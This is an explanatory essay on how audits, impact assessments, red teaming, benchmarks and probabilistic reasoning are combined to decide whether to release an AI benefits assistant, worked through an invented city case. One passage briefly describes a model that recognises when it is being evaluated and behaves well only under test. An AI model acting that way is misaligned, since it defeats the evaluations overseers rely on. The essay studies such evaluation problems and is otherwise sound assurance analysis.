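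Funding can also compromise an auditor's independence. Most AI assessment organisations are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but they don't consider this enough, because an auditor may still want the next contract. In other industries, rules commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a firm specialising in auditing them could hardly keep every client below that share.

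Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. The evidence on these alternatives is thin, and Brundage and colleagues endorse none of them, though they say payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. Their own institute, AVERI, also has interests to declare. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. Two of the paper's many authors work for that firm.

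Finally, an audit loses its value if the organisation releases something different from what the auditor examined. Even if the underlying model is the same, changes to its instructions, filters, tools or memory can alter how often it does harm. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They report that providers sometimes substitute a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded, or update a model halfway through an evaluation. AAL-2 auditors would compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models to detect a switch. Certificates would lapse when something material changed, but people have not yet agreed on what counts as material.

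The city auditor confirmed that the tested version was the one due for release, but that confirmation would no longer be reliable if the city rewrote the assistant's instructions the following week.

### When the auditor finds a fault

An auditor who runs tests can produce the same kind of evidence as a red team. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor spent three weeks testing a system and found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. As with any clean result, a reader should ask how often the same auditor would have caught an unsafe system. Their sample conclusion for AAL-2 provides a different kind of evidence, because the auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company had followed its own release procedure.

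The two kinds of finding can appear in one report, and the decision-maker has to separate them. If the city's auditor had asked about deadlines in the second language and received a wrong answer, that would be a demonstrated failure, to weigh with the third red-team campaign, and also a reason to trust the city's benchmark less as a guide to the whole service. Counting the failure itself under both "tests" and "audit" would exaggerate it.

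Some auditors aim to examine both the system and how its builders worked. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination "assurance" and reserves "audit" for an examination of outcomes, usually after release. In its method, an assessor interviews everyone involved, from managers to the people the system affects, and inspects the data, models and test results. The assessor then grades each stage against a table of good practice and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and also interviewed six experts. They found problems particular to each system.

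This is early evidence, and the researchers who designed the method also ran the two trials. They treat it as widely accepted that a better process causes better outcomes, and do not try to prove it. A high grade for process is therefore a reason to believe the developer's records, but only weak evidence that the system rarely does harm.

The city auditor also found that complaint logs are deleted after seven days. This weakens the case for a staged release, even though it isn't a fault in the assistant and has no bearing on whether the benchmark was run honestly.

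### Canada's scoring formula

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire as its impact assessment. Departments must complete it before they use software to make or support an administrative decision about a person. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dates from May 2026. Officials answer the questions when design begins and again before launch, and publish the final results.

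| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Risk reduction and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The raw impact score, R, is the total for the six risk areas. The mitigation score, M, reduces it only if M reaches 80% of the maximum, which is 61.6 points:

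current score = R if M is below 61.6

current score = 0.85 × R if M is 61.6 or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above.

The Canadian rules don't bind a city and might not cover a chatbot that only gives advice, but the benefits assistant can still be scored under them as an example. Suppose it gets 12 points for project, 9 for system, 8 for algorithm, 4 for decision, 30 for impact and 27 for data. The raw score is 90, or 53% of the maximum. A mitigation score of 61 brings no deduction and leaves the assistant at Level III, while a score of 62 brings a 15% deduction, which lowers the current score to 76.5, or 45%, and puts the assistant at Level II.

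That single point triggers the whole deduction, because a mitigation score of 61 has the same effect as a score of zero. Under the published ranges, the deduction moves any project with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and any project with a raw score from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. The formula also doesn't account for whether the mitigation is relevant to the risk. Points for protecting claimants' privacy would help the city reach the deduction even though the hazard is a wrong deadline.

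The raw score is also an imperfect measure of potential harm, because data questions carry more points than impact questions. A project that handles sensitive records but does little harm may score as high as one that could cost people their income.

The level then determines what the department must do. The peer-review requirements below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the others come from the 2023 text of its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

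| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias before launch, then monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| A human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

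In the example, the extra mitigation point would remove the need for a human decision and for the department head's approval, but would not change the peer review. The directive imposes the same duty to test at every level. At higher levels, it requires more reviewers and more senior approval, but not larger samples or lower failure rates. A department that wanted stricter tests for higher-stakes systems would have to set those requirements itself.

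### Who checks the answers

Officials fill in the Canadian questionnaire about their own project and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on risk questions it can make a project look less risky than it is. If the city's staff didn't know the answers to risk questions worth 6 of their 90 points, the raw score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and the assistant would drop to Level II.

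Peer review is the main protection against wrong answers. Reviewers compare the answers with the project's documents and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they must stop until the department resolves it. They don't have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department chooses the reviewers and can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason. It may also pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work.

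The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the employment-insurance workload lists a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. Under the version of the tool then in use, this put the system at Level I. Level I projects get no peer review, so the score determines whether anyone outside the project checks it. The score may well be right, but the public can judge it only from the department's answers.

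### The American and European rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to carry out both tests and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. The rules largely continue those of the previous administration, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. However, they merge its separate categories for rights and safety.

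Before using such a system, an agency has to run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If it can't see the vendor's model, it may query the service itself, or send the vendor test data and receive the results. With the second method, the agency relies on the vendor to report on its own product, so an independent check would be especially valuable. The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, data quality and effects on privacy and civil rights. It also has to compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. The city's four reports contain no such comparison.

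Small, short pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them. The National Archives has said it will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

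Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 of them about the deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Its *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the Labor Department, NASA and the State Department among those that had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying may be correct, since a system can fall into a listed category without being the principal basis for any decision, but it is also the easiest way to comply. FedScoop reported that agencies' 2025 compliance plans had already shown differences in how carefully they decided which systems were high-impact.

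The EU's fundamental rights assessment is not yet compulsory. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, including those that determine eligibility for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first group is the one that needs the assessment. The Act does not require the assessment to include a measured failure rate.

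### Whether assessments change decisions

Self-reporting is a known weakness of government oversight of AI. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked the lists of AI systems that 20 agencies compiled for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate entries from 15 of them. Two agencies listed systems that they later decided were not AI. An impact assessment requires much harder judgements than deciding whether a system exists and what stage it has reached.

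During the third review of Canada's directive, people whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted asked for better assessments, stronger oversight and a study of whether the existing requirements work. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress, and they have revised its questions and scoring several times. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses published assessments to find out how software affects his clients' cases. This is useful, but it comes after the government has decided to use the system.

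There is very little evidence on how often an assessment has stopped or altered a release. FedScoop's survey comes closest, but it measures compliance with a deadline, so an agency that filled in every form and changed nothing would count as a success. An agency that reclassified a system to avoid the form changed its paperwork, but there is no sign that it changed the system.

Assessments would be more likely to affect decisions if they included measured outcomes. Amsterdam, for example, tested its welfare-fraud model in a live pilot before deciding whether to keep it. The city in the invented case could start measuring outcomes before it releases anything. Its staff already answer questions about deadlines in both languages, so it could check a sample of their answers and count how many would have cost a claimant a payment.

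## Pass marks, weighted scores and vetoes

The city has four reports on its benefits assistant and needs a rule for turning them into one decision. The simplest rules start by giving each report a score. Suppose staff score the reports out of 100, where higher is better. They give 40 to the red teaming, 60 to the audit, 30 to the impact assessment and 100 to the benchmark, where the assistant had no failures in 520 prompts. They set the pass mark at 70. The case and the scores are fictional.

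The strictest rule requires every report to reach the pass mark. A veto blocks release only if at least one report scores very badly, here below 35, regardless of the other scores. A weighted score is the sum of the reports' scores, each multiplied by a weight. It is compensatory, meaning that a good result on one report can make up for a bad result on another.

| Rule | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
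| Every report must reach 70 | 100, 40, 60, 30 | Fail, on three of the four |
| Equal weights of 25% | 25 + 10 + 15 + 7.5 = 57.5 | Fail |
| Weights of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% | 50 + 8 + 12 + 3 = 73 | Pass |
| Either set of weights, with a veto below 35 | Impact assessment scores 30 | Blocked |

Without the veto, the weights decide the outcome. If the benchmark has weight w and the other three reports share the rest equally, the total is 100w + 43.3(1 − w), which reaches 70 when w is about 47%. Staff who wanted to release the assistant would only have to argue that the benchmark deserves about half the weight. With the second set of weights, the total would still have been 70 if the impact assessment had scored zero, so the assistant would have passed however badly a wrong answer could hurt claimants.

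A fourth rule ranks the criteria by importance. The decision-maker compares the options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie. Suppose the city compares the full assistant with an English-only version that scores 100, 90, 60 and 20, losing points on impact because it shuts some claimants out. If the benchmark comes first and red teaming second, the English-only version wins. If the impact assessment comes first, the full assistant wins by 30 to 20, despite scoring 50 points lower on red teaming. A decision-maker who uses this rule assumes that no gain on a lower criterion is worth even the smallest loss on a higher one.

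### What adding scores assumes

A weighted score is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Morton (2017) explains in *Multiattribute value elicitation* that the numbers have to represent strength of preference. A thirsty person may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefer either to no iced drink, so tea and coffee should have similar scores and no iced drink a much lower one. Likewise, the city's red-team scale makes sense only if an improvement from 30 to 40 is worth as much as one from 60 to 70.

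The weights determine how many points on one scale make up for a point lost on another. If the benchmark is weighted at 50% and the impact assessment at 10%, one point on the benchmark is worth five on the impact assessment. People who set weights by asking which report is more important may never consider whether they would accept that trade.

Staff also had to turn the auditor's mixed opinion into a number. If they had scored it 40 instead of 60, the second total would have been 69 and the assistant would have failed.

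In the theory set out in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, adding scores also requires mutual preferential independence, meaning that preferences among options that differ on only some criteria must not depend on the fixed levels of the others. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that the textbook and some published applications omit measurability, the assumption about strength of preference. Without that assumption, the totals may rank the options correctly, but the size of the gap between 73 and 57.5 has no meaning.

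Morton gives an example in which independence fails. A house buyer may value extra space when the price is low, because they have money left for parties, but at a high price the same space only means more cleaning. No fixed number of points for space would be right at both prices. Health economists face a similar problem with length and quality of life, so they multiply the two, because a life extension of zero length is worth nothing at any quality of life.

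The benchmark and the audit interact in much the same way, because the audit shows how far to trust the benchmark. If the auditor had found that the city tested the wrong version, a weighted sum could have scored the audit at zero and would still have given the benchmark its full 50 points.

### Outranking, and the effect of extra options

Bernard Roy, a French researcher, developed a family of methods called ELECTRE that limit this kind of compensation. Roy (1991), in *The outranking approach and the foundations of electre methods*, sets out their basis. In a simple version, option A outranks option B, meaning that it counts as at least as good, if it meets two conditions:

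- the criteria on which A is at least as good as B have a combined weight of at least s;
- B is not ahead of A by more than a veto threshold v on any criterion.

The city could compare its assistant with an imaginary system that scores 70 on everything. Suppose s is 60% and v is 35 points. The assistant scores at least 70 only on the benchmark, which has a weight of at most 50%, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because the assistant is 40 points behind on the impact assessment. The size of its lead on the benchmark, 30 points, makes no difference here, whereas in the weighted sum those points offset the low scores elsewhere.

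*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) lists other advantages, including that the methods can handle qualitative criteria and different kinds of scales. They can also treat two options as incomparable when there are no clear grounds for preferring either, which would suit a decision-maker who wants to know when the evidence conflicts. However, the methods work best with more than five criteria, and the city has four.

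Outranking may also fail to produce a usable ranking. Bouyssou notes that the relation is in general neither complete nor transitive. Two options may each fail to outrank the other, and A may outrank B and B outrank C without A outranking C. Figueira and colleagues also list as a weakness that adding an option nobody would choose can change the order of the others.

Some AI benchmarks have the same fault. HELM, a large benchmark for language models, summarises accuracy by mean win rate, the share of competing models that a model beats, averaged across tests. Suppose assistant A beats assistant B on the first two of three tests and loses on the third, which gives them win rates of 67% and 33%. The evaluator then adds two assistants that finish behind both A and B on the first two tests, but behind only B on the third. A's win rate stays at 67%, but B's rises to 78% and B takes first place,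 although neither assistant has changed. A fixed pass mark avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which other systems are in the comparison.

### Risk matrices

An assessor may combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

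*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, based on a US military standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, because both fall in the top frequency band and the single large leak is more severe. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

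Reversals are worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, a pattern that successful safety work tends to produce. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is rated "low", and its expected harm, the product of the two, is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 is rated "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.035. In this example, every "medium" hazard has a lower expected harm than every "low" one, so using the matrix to decide which of the two is worse gives poorer results than choosing at random.

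The problem may be less severe with real data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested it on 12 infections that patients can get from blood transfusions. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation, −0.81, yet the matrix put the recorded infections in broadly the right order. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding artificial data points based on the trend in the real ones. The matrix did lose detail even on the real data, because its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. They conclude that a matrix can inform a decision but shouldn't drive it.

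Careful colouring can prevent the worst reversals, but it limits how a matrix can rate rare, severe harms. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains Cox's proof that a consistent three-by-three matrix with three colours has only one possible colouring. The lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band must be entirely green, and only the cell that is highest on both can be red. A rare catastrophe would therefore be green, so an organisation that wants to treat such a harm as unacceptable needs a separate rule for it.

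Some methods multiply ratings instead of looking them up in a grid. Engineers, for example, often multiply ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number. On ten-point scales, a hazard with the maximum severity of 10 gets 40 if its other two ratings are 2, while a hazard rated 4 on all three gets 64. A 2026 report on quality checks in particle therapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, warns that this multiplication isn't formally valid when the ratings don't correspond to well-defined intervals.

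Defining the bands in numbers helps with one of Cox's complaints, that different people can rate the same risk differently. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) ties each likelihood level to stated odds, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Two assessors with the same estimate will then choose the same level. Each level still covers a tenfold range, so failure rates of 1 in 110 and 1 in 990 get the same rating.

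### The cost of many gates

Vetoes and compulsory passes prevent good scores from hiding a severe harm, but they also stop acceptable systems when a test gives a false alarm. Suppose a system has to pass ten tests, and each wrongly fails an acceptable system 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, an acceptable system passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the rule wrongly holds back about 40% of acceptable systems. With 20 tests, it would hold back about 64%. These shares are lower if the errors tend to fall on the same systems, and would be only 5% if the errors coincided completely.

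By the same arithmetic, ten independent gates that each catch only 30% of unsafe systems will together catch 97% of them. An official who starts with a 20% chance that a system is unsafe should raise it to 38% after learning that the system failed at least one gate. Most of the systems held back would therefore be acceptable. Whether that matters depends on the loss ratio. A city that considers an unsafe release 20 times as bad as a needless delay should still wait at 38%.

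Staff can reduce false alarms by repeating each failed test and blocking release only if the system fails again. If the repeat is independent, this cuts the share of acceptable systems blocked from 40% to 2.5%, but it also cuts the share of unsafe systems caught from 97% to 61%.

A veto is easier to justify when it depends on a failure that testers can reproduce, like the one from the city's third red-team campaign. If the city barred the assistant's release in any language with such a failure, it would block the second-language service and still have to judge the English one separately.

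In the invented scoring, by contrast, the veto comes from the impact assessment's score of 30, which reflects how much a claimant could lose and how many claimants write in the second language. Fixing the assistant would change neither, so the veto could block even a version that never gave wrong advice.

Frontier developers' policies also use capability thresholds as gates, while Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, refuses to rely on fixed gates for its software releases.

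### NIST's tree of measurements

NIST has tried combining several kinds of test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot report, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, covers seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to plan meals, plan travel or discuss television series without revealing spoilers. These harmless tasks stood in for serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

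The pilot had three testing levels. Model testing used fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to break each application's rules, and in field testing, people made ordinary requests. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST combined the answers in a measurement tree called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Using means or medians, the tree summarises the answers to each question, combines the questions into separate scores for annotators and testers, and combines those into a score for each testing level. The final index is the highest of the three testing-level scores.

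NIST (2025) published results for three of the applications. The last row below is a simple average, added for comparison.

| Score out of 10 | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| CoRIx (highest score) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

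Each application's index came from a different kind of test, which is a good argument for running all three. Taking the maximum also stops a good result in one kind of test from offsetting a bad one in another. An average would have lowered the meal planner's score by about a third.

Good scores can still offset bad ones lower in the tree. Annotators gave the travel planner 7.41 for superfluous information in field testing, but its overall field-testing score was only 2.36. The averaging hid wordiness here, but it could hide a serious fault just as easily, because the pilot weighted the questions equally and a broken safety rule, or guardrail, counted no more than unnatural dialogue. NIST intends to explore weights, which would again raise the question of who sets them.

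The guardrail question also combined two opposite errors, releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content. Before calibration, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 judgements on it.

Taking the maximum makes the index sensitive to noise. The meal planner's 6.30 came from model testing, which had only eight prompts for that task, all about hamburgers and hot dogs. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that small samples drove the high score. They suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The index has no margin of error to help readers choose between these explanations.

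For this reason, Greenberg and colleagues do not use the index to rank models. Their mathematical definition of an ordering would also leave many pairs of trees unranked, because one tree ranks below another only if both have the same structure and its score is no higher at every point. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA tests for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes, so a CoRIx score should not serve as a pass mark. NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

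### Fixing the rules in advance

People can adjust any decision rule after they see the results. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) try to prevent this by turning the whole assessment into a program. An assessor inspects specified records, such as vulnerability scans and lists of software components, and scores each security control from 0 to 3 against written criteria. Fixed rules convert those scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each attack technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. A separate level records the impact of a successful attack.

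A numbered policy file contains every judgement behind the rules, including which controls count against which attacks. Anyone with the same file and the same control scores gets the same result and can trace it back to the records. Huang and colleagues also proved that some properties of the rules hold for all possible scores. For example, the program always returns a result within the permitted range, and strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible.

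A test of the framework covered five open-source AI projects. Raising a selected group of controls to the top score lowered an aggregate risk index from 198 to 184 for KServe, a tool for running AI models, and from 324 to 266 for a project called Cassava Example. The worst-case risk did not change, because some attacks depended on controls outside the selected group. A release rule would therefore have recorded an improvement if it used the aggregate index, but not if it used the worst case.

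The proofs show that the program applies its rules consistently, but people choose the rules, and the program would apply bad ones just as consistently. The framework also doesn't estimate how often attacks will occur, so its levels can't go into the likelihood-ratio formula. It would be most useful to the city as a model of procedure. If staff had recorded the weights, scoring criteria and veto before the tests began, an auditor could have checked whether anyone changed them to turn a 57.5 into a 73.

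## Combining the evidence with probabilities

A weighted score makes the benchmark and the red teaming compete for points. Probability treats both as evidence about one question, whether the assistant is unsafe, and each finding counts according to its likelihood ratio. If the findings are independent, in a sense explained below, the city can multiply the ratios:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for finding 1 × ratio for finding 2 × …

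### The benefits assistant in numbers

Suppose officials start from even odds that the assistant is unsafe. They assume that an unsafe assistant would give the harmful advice on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. They also assume that a red-team campaign would have a 40% chance of finding the failure in an unsafe assistant and a 5% chance in an acceptable one. These figures are invented and differ from those in the earlier examples.

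As shown earlier, the 520 clean benchmark answers have a ratio of 0.073 at these harm rates. Each of the two clean campaigns has a ratio of 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, and the campaign that found the failure has a ratio of 0.4/0.05, or 8. Multiplying the ratios for all three campaigns gives (0.6/0.95)^2 × 8, or 3.19.

| Step | All evidence pooled | English only | Second language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
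| Benchmark ratio | 0.073 | 0.073 | No prompts |
| Campaign ratio | 3.19 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Posterior odds | 0.23 | 0.029 | 8 |
| Chance that it is unsafe | 19% | 2.8% | 89% |
| Verdict at a limit of 0.05 | Hold back | Release | Hold back |

The city's loss ratio is 20, so the release passes only if the odds are at most 1/20, or 0.05. Pooling all the evidence gives odds of 0.23, so the release fails.

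The pooled figure is misleading, however, because clean results in English can offset a failure in another language. Another 305 English prompts without a failure would bring the pooled odds down to the limit, and the city could then release the assistant to everyone without further testing in the language where the red team made it fail.

Splitting the evidence by language avoids this. The English service passes and the second-language service fails, so the rule supports an English-only release. The audit and the impact assessment have no ratios of their own, but both contribute to the decision. The evidence is split because the auditor found that every benchmark prompt was in English, and the impact assessment informs the loss ratio.

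Kaur measures evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which turns the multiplication into addition. The benchmark supplies 3.8 bits in favour of the assistant and each clean campaign supplies 0.7, while the failure supplies 3 bits against it. Most of the evidence behind the English verdict therefore comes from the benchmark.

### When the sources are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent once the state of the system is fixed. Among unsafe assistants, a clean benchmark must not change the chance of a clean campaign, and the same must hold among acceptable ones. Otherwise the city has to replace the campaign's ratio with one that takes the benchmark into account:

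P(clean campaign | clean benchmark, unsafe) / P(clean campaign | clean benchmark, acceptable)

Suppose the English red teams only repeated the benchmark's prompts, and the assistant answered them as before. An assistant that had passed the benchmark would be certain to pass the campaigns too, whether or not it was unsafe. The corrected ratio would then be 1, so the campaigns would add no evidence. The English odds would return to 0.073, which is above the limit, so the verdict would change.

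One original campaign would be enough for the English release to pass again, because 0.073 × 0.63 is 0.046. If officials don't know what the red teams did, they can estimate the probability that both campaigns were repeats. The release still passes if that probability is below about 45%. Officials could find out with little effort by reading the campaign logs.

Dependence can also come from the system under test. Kaur considers a model that recognises when it is being evaluated and then follows a single strategy for behaving well. Every test result reflects that same strategy, so the tests together can't provide more evidence than the strategy reveals about the model, however many of the same kind are added.

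A Bayesian network is a diagram of such connections. Each node is an uncertain quantity, and each arrow marks a direct dependence. Every node has a table of the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. When someone observes the value of one node, software can update the probabilities throughout the network.

The split by language assumed that the assistant's safety in one language is unrelated to its safety in the other. But both services use the same underlying model, which may have learned a wrong deadline. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that the assistant is unsafe in both languages, a 40% chance that it is acceptable in both, and a 10% chance of each mixed case. The starting odds are still even for each language, but the failure in the second language now multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe in English by 2.75, to 0.080, and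 the English release fails. The clean English results also lower the odds that it is unsafe in the second language, but only from 8 to 2.2.

Whether the English service passes therefore depends on how closely the two languages are linked. With no link, there would be a 50% chance that the assistant has the same status in both languages. If officials put that chance above about 67%, the English service does not pass.

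### Arguments with two legs

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long combined different kinds of evidence for a single claim. They call this a multi-legged argument. One leg might be statistical testing and the other a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain used two legs to support a claim about its reactor shutdown software.

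Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much a second leg adds. The work revises a conference paper, *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003). Each leg has two sources of doubt. Its assumptions are false with probability p, and even if they are true, the evidence leaves a doubt α about the claim. If the claim is treated as false whenever the assumptions are, the doubt from one leg is at most:

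p + α(1 − p)

With both values at 10%, the doubt is 19% and the confidence is 81%. More testing reduces α but does nothing about p, so no amount of testing can bring the doubt below 10%. A second leg can help because the city would need both sets of assumptions to be false before it lost all support for the claim. If r is the probability of that, the doubt is at most:

r + α(1 − r)

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
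|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (the value if they fail independently) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The confidence stops at 90% because this formula is based on the cautious assumption that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. If two sound legs gave certainty, the confidence could reach 97.2% with independent assumptions. Combining different kinds of legs can also give higher confidence. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, a testing leg alone gives 81% and a proof leg alone gives 90%, but together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

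Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is realistic. If engineers discover that their tests misrepresented real use, they have reason to suspect that they misunderstood other things too, including the specification. Even separate teams can share mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that overconfidence persisted for more than a century despite a worldwide community of independent researchers.

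### When good news lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a Bayesian network for an argument that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The argument has two legs, testing and proof. Engineers can be wrong about the specification, which the proof relies on, and about the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test output is correct. The network links these two possible errors because someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both wrong.

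In one example each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. Other beliefs about the same network gave less encouraging results:

| Confidence in the claim | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| After a successful proof | 96.6% | 67.02% |
| After tests with no failures | 99.96% | 70.8% |
| After both | 96.7% | 67.03% |

In example A, a successful proof raises confidence on its own but lowers it after the tests. Under the network's assumptions, any system passes a proof against a wrong specification, but only an essentially perfect system passes against a correct one. The chance of an essentially perfect system in example A is below 1%, so a successful proof suggests that the specification may be wrong. After the tests, it raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%, which makes an unreliable system more likely.

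In example B, nearly 20,000 tests without a failure would have raised confidence by more than 11 percentage points on their own, but they add almost nothing to the confidence already gained from a successful proof.

Littlewood and Wright found these examples by searching for unusual combinations of beliefs, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. Some of the beliefs look implausible, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. The cautious assumption about wrong specifications also strengthens the effect. But even with only six nodes, the network behaved in ways that surprised the researchers. They warn against naively trusting the results of simply putting numbers into a network like this one.

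The same effect occurs in the city's case with ordinary numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the benchmark's grading software misses every harmful answer. An acceptable assistant would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 7% of the time, but a broken grader would report a clean result every time. A clean result therefore raises the chance that the grader is broken from 1% to about 20%, and the benchmark's ratio weakens from 0.073 to 0.18. The English odds rise to 0.074 and the release fails.

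### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When there is no data, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting and combining experts' estimates, and engineers have used it for decades in fields such as nuclear safety.

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, works in rounds. Experts read the same briefing and give their estimates separately, with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). A newer variant, the IDEA protocol, lets experts discuss their first estimates to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and the organisers combine their revised answers mathematically.

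Neither procedure tests whether the experts estimate well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study with 272 participants, required them to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to the field. These criteria select for experience, which may not make someone's probability estimates accurate.

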